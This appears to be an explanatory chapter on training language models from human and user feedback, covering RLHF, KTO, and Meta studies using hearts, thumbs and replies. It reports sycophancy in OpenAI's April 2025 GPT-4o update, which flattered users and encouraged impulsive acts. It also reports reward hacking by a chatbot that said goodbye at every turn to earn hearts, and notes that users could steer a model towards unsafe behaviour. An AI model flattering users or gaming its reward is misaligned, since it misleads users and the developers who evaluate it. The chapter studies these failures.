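The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, summarise in a few steps. Developers first train a model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers from these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula that also appears in Pref-GUIDE. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

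$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities $\pi$ have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without this penalty, the model could learn to produce ungrammatical text that happens to score well.

### Comparing rewards or comparing mistakes

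Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who introduced TAMER, later worked with others on what people compare when they state a preference. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers two models of a person choosing between two clips of behaviour. Both use the Bradley–Terry formula with a total score $G$ for each clip, but they define $G$ differently. Most preference-learning systems assume that $G$ is the sum of the rewards in the clip. In the alternative model, $G$ is the sum of the optimal advantages, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which compare each action with the best one available. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. Regret is the same sum with the sign reversed, so people who follow this model tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

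Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the first model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But each step away also adds a step to the remaining distance, so each has a regret of 2 and the second clip has a total regret of 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what people would do. Knox and colleagues had already found in 2022 that the regret model also fitted a set of real human preferences better.

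If people do judge by regret, a designer who assumes they judge by summed reward still fits the right formula, but the learned "reward" is actually an estimate of the optimal advantage. If the estimate is perfect, using it as reward is harmless, even for an agent that plans ahead. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent can't gain by repeating a loop of actions, and the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. The agent may even learn faster, because Ng and colleagues' shaping method produces this same reward when the potential is the optimal state value.

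A real estimate has errors, and one of them is hard to avoid. As with Pref-GUIDE, preferences don't determine where zero is, so every learned value may be shifted by the same amount. In the corridor, with a cost of 1 per step and no discounting, the exact and shifted values would be:

| Step | Optimal advantage | Learned value, shifted by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, from the start or the middle | 0 | 1.5 |
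| Back, from the middle to the start | −2 | −0.5 |
| Back, into the wall at the start | −1 | 0.5 |

A dog that treats the shifted values as rewards gets 3 by going to the goal, but it gains 1 on every round trip between the start and the middle and can repeat the trip forever. If it instead takes the step with the highest value each time, it goes straight to the goal. TAMER chooses actions this way, and Knox and colleagues recommend it when preferences reflect regret. Shifting the values in the other direction makes an agent that should patrol forever end the episode instead.

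They checked this in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grid worlds, using synthetic preferences generated from the regret model. The two ways of using the learned values led to different performance in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they had correctly predicted the better method from whether the highest total for any loop was positive or negative. Showing clips that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each further step, moved the learned values closer to the right zero point, but not all the way.

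The problem disappears in the usual training of chatbots because developers treat each answer as a single step and set the discount to 0. Only the ranking of answers to the same prompt then matters, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The same code works whether the designer calls the score a reward or an advantage, but Knox and colleagues argue that "advantage" makes more sense. Ignoring later rewards would be hard to justify in a long conversation, but an advantage already takes the future into account. The same argument supports TAMER's myopia, and it has the same weakness here, since it works only if the people who compare two answers consider where each would lead the conversation. If a developer added up the scores over a conversation, the zero point would matter again, and the chatbot could learn to prolong conversations or cut them short for no good reason.

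Unlike COACH's advantage, the optimal advantage of a step stays the same as the agent improves, so the regret model can't account for trainers whose feedback depends on how the agent has been behaving.

### KTO: learning from single labels

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is evaluative feedback. Standard RLHF cannot use this feedback directly because it needs pairs of answers to compare. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) learns from single answers labelled good or bad. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

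For each labelled answer, KTO calculates how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the answers that the current model would give, which equals the KL divergence from the starting model. With $\sigma$ as the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, training tries to increase

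$$\sigma\bigl(\beta(r - z_0)\bigr)\ \text{for a good answer} \qquad \sigma\bigl(\beta(z_0 - r)\bigr)\ \text{for a bad one}$$

A label affects the model most when $r$ is at the reference point $z_0$. When $\beta(r-z_0)$ reaches 4, the model has already made the good answer much more probable, and the label has only 7% of its maximum effect. The effect is equally small at −4, where the model gives an answer labelled good such a low probability that KTO in effect treats the label as a likely mistake. This protects against noisy labels, but it can also discard correct labels on hard examples.

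Like COACH's advantage, $Q - V$, the expression $r - z_0$ is a quantity minus its average under the current policy. In both methods, praise has less effect as the model masters the behaviour. But $r$ measures how far training has moved the model, not how good people find the answer. In COACH, the trainer makes the comparison and can withdraw praise as the agent improves, whereas in KTO the algorithm makes it, and a label of "good" always pushes the answer's probability up, however good the model's other answers have become. KTO's baseline is also less specific, because it uses one $z_0$ for a whole batch of prompts, estimated by matching each prompt with the answer to another, while COACH allows a different baseline for every state.

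Removing the reference point lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 49.5% on a test of school mathematics and from 52.6% to 49.0% on a set of reasoning tasks. Across models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed DPO (direct preference optimization), a popular method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, KTO still did better than DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples and gave the remaining good ones more weight. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which left no pairs and 72% less data. The KTO model's answers then beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, but the margin of error was about 4 points, so this is closer to a tie.

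KTO may also cope better than DPO with disagreement between people. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, and $\beta$ is 0.1. DPO's optimal policy favours the minority's choice if the starting model was more than about 58 times as likely to give that answer as the majority's. KTO's update still shifts probability towards the majority's choice.

The researchers made most of these labels from comparisons by calling the preferred answer good and the other one bad, whereas Pref-GUIDE turns ratings into comparisons. The results therefore show that a model can learn from single labels, but they do not show that ordinary users' clicks are as informative as the judgements of people asked to compare two answers.

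### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

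The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and added fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company published no comparison of versions with and without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change in behaviour the ratings caused.

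The checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and decided to launch because users had responded well. Such trials measure, among other things, the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly, these ratings can't reveal that training on them has made the model flatter users.

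OpenAI afterwards promised to:

- include tests for sycophancy in its release process;
- block a launch over problems of behaviour, even when the numbers look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would address part of the problem, but a person can also stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that agrees with everything.

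### Hearts, thumbs and the users who don't click

Meta published a much more detailed experiment a few weeks later. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one. They trained a model on a million answers to predict whether an answer would get a heart, counting every answer without one as a negative example. They raised the share of answers with hearts in the training data to 10%, since the model would otherwise have seen very few. Then they trained chatbots on a mixture of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

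| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, the largest gain is from about 1,000 hearts per million answers to 1,280. The smaller gain could be from 1% to 19%, and that range is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts from the same user as independent.

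Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained chatbot sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Unlike the dog's praise loop, this would happen even at a discount of 0, where only the next heart counts, because the chatbot has learned that goodbyes predict hearts.

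Treating silence as negative also looks odd compared with SABL. Suppose half of all answers are good, and users give a heart to 0.2% of the good ones and none of the bad ones. Silence then lowers the probability that an answer was good from 50% to 49.95%, so the label "negative" is hardly justified as a judgement of quality, though it is correct as a prediction of hearts. The predictor worked well for that purpose. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave. But it also learned factors besides quality that make people click, such as the topic and the point in the conversation.

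Users who rate good and bad answers at different rates can distort even a simple count of ratings. In an example from *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), 5% of interactions get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down. If half the answers are in fact good, users rate 10% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, and the approval rate among the ratings is only 33%. The paper is about estimating quality rather than training, but the arithmetic applies to both.

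A second team at Meta decided against using such signals directly as reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's models of users' thumbs-up reactions agreed well with its main reward model, which learned from trained annotators' comparisons. But users tended to react to the final answer rather than to a helpful clarifying question before it, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions. Users also reacted at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The share of positive reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could score an answer by its topic instead of its quality. It also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

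The first two problems are versions of the delay that TAMER and COACH handle with credit windows and traces. Those methods assume a delay of seconds, but here the delay is a number of messages that depends on what the user was waiting for. Nie and colleagues used the thumbs-up predictions only to help rank candidate answers for the training data. They don't report how large the biases were. They decided this after a failed version in which the chatbot overfitted to the reward models in general, so their decision doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up ratings.

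### Replies as feedback

Far more users reply than click. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% were further attempts at a request that included some feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Sophie's trainers, by contrast, gave mostly praise. The likely reason is that a chatbot user who asks for a correction gets a better answer, while praise gets the user nothing. (The 26.5% includes people who merely refined their request, so not all of it is criticism.)

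In one of Jin and colleagues' methods, the model rewrites its answer using the user's reply and is then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. In a second method, for requests with no follow-up, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model picks the best and worst for that user based on a summary of the user's past conversations. This second method reached a 77.9% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges the answers. For mathematics, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out which step was wrong without correcting it, and average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

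Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, derive something like an advantage from the reply itself. The model calculates the probability of each word or word fragment $y_i$ in its answer twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message $o$ added to the prompt:

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

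Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that word. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the first word of the explanation had a probability of 0.4 before the complaint and 0.1 after it, its advantage is −1.39, and training makes that word less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly the same and the model learns almost nothing.

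As in COACH, the comparison is with the current policy, so a complaint about something the model no longer does has little effect. But the model itself makes the comparison, so the method works only as well as the model interprets the complaint. In the main experiment, the users had been replying to older OpenAI models, not to the models being trained. The data contained about 20,000 conversations, and the researchers left out some 6,000 in which the user never replied. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With a random sample of conversations instead of a selection rich in feedback, it rose to 50.7%, while the score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

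Written feedback can help even when it comes from a model instead of a person. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the same model to give written advice and scores. Training on the advice led to a win rate of 40.0%, compared with 37.3% for training on the scores.

The four systems that use live or logged signals from people deal with missing feedback in different ways:

| System | Signal | When the user gives none |
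|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Heart | Counts as a negative example |
| Nie and colleagues | Thumbs-up, or continuing the chat | Counts as "no reaction" in a prediction used for ranking |
| Jin and colleagues | Reply | A reward model stands in for the user |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Next message | The conversation is left out |

Unlike I-SABL, none of them infers what a particular user's silence means. One conversation per user, with hardly any clicks, may provide too little data to infer this.

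Researchers disagree about how useful users' replies are. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on them improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suspect that the problem is how researchers measure success. They planted errors in good answers and had models revise them, with or without feedback that pointed to the problem. A large model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without, while a small model fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without. When the large model had fixed an error only with feedback, a strong model acting as judge preferred the corrected answer just 55% of the time.

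On real conversations, feedback raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89% and the small one's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable because a model judged whether each problem was solved, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The study also tested revisions rather than training. It still gives good reason to doubt small gains or losses on benchmarks judged by a model, including those above.

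### Where a user differs from a trainer

A trainer wants the agent to learn and can watch whether it does, while a chatbot user usually wants an answer. The model typically stays the same for the rest of the conversation, so the user never finds out how a rating affected it. Trainers in Knox and Stone's maze turned to punishment when praise didn't work, but a chatbot user has no way to notice that a rating has backfired. COACH's assumption that feedback depends on the agent's current policy is also harder to defend here, because a user sees only a few answers and knows little about how the model usually behaves. None of these studies tests whether people rate the same answer differently when they are used to a better model.

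Users also don't share a target policy. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered the feedback in real conversations, only 48% of it seemed to apply to everyone who might ask the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan, the model shouldn't learn to give everyone vegan recipes. Jin and colleagues found that 36% of a sample of 5,000 WildChat users preferred concise answers and 50% preferred expansive ones. Advise could treat a wrong label as an error with a known probability, but two users who rate the same long answer differently may both be right.

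Finally, a virtual dog's trainer decides what counts as success, whereas a chatbot's developer has aims that users may not share. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counter the users' signal. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that if a model learns from users' replies, people could deliberately steer it towards unsafe behaviour. Their method can't distinguish such replies from honest corrections.
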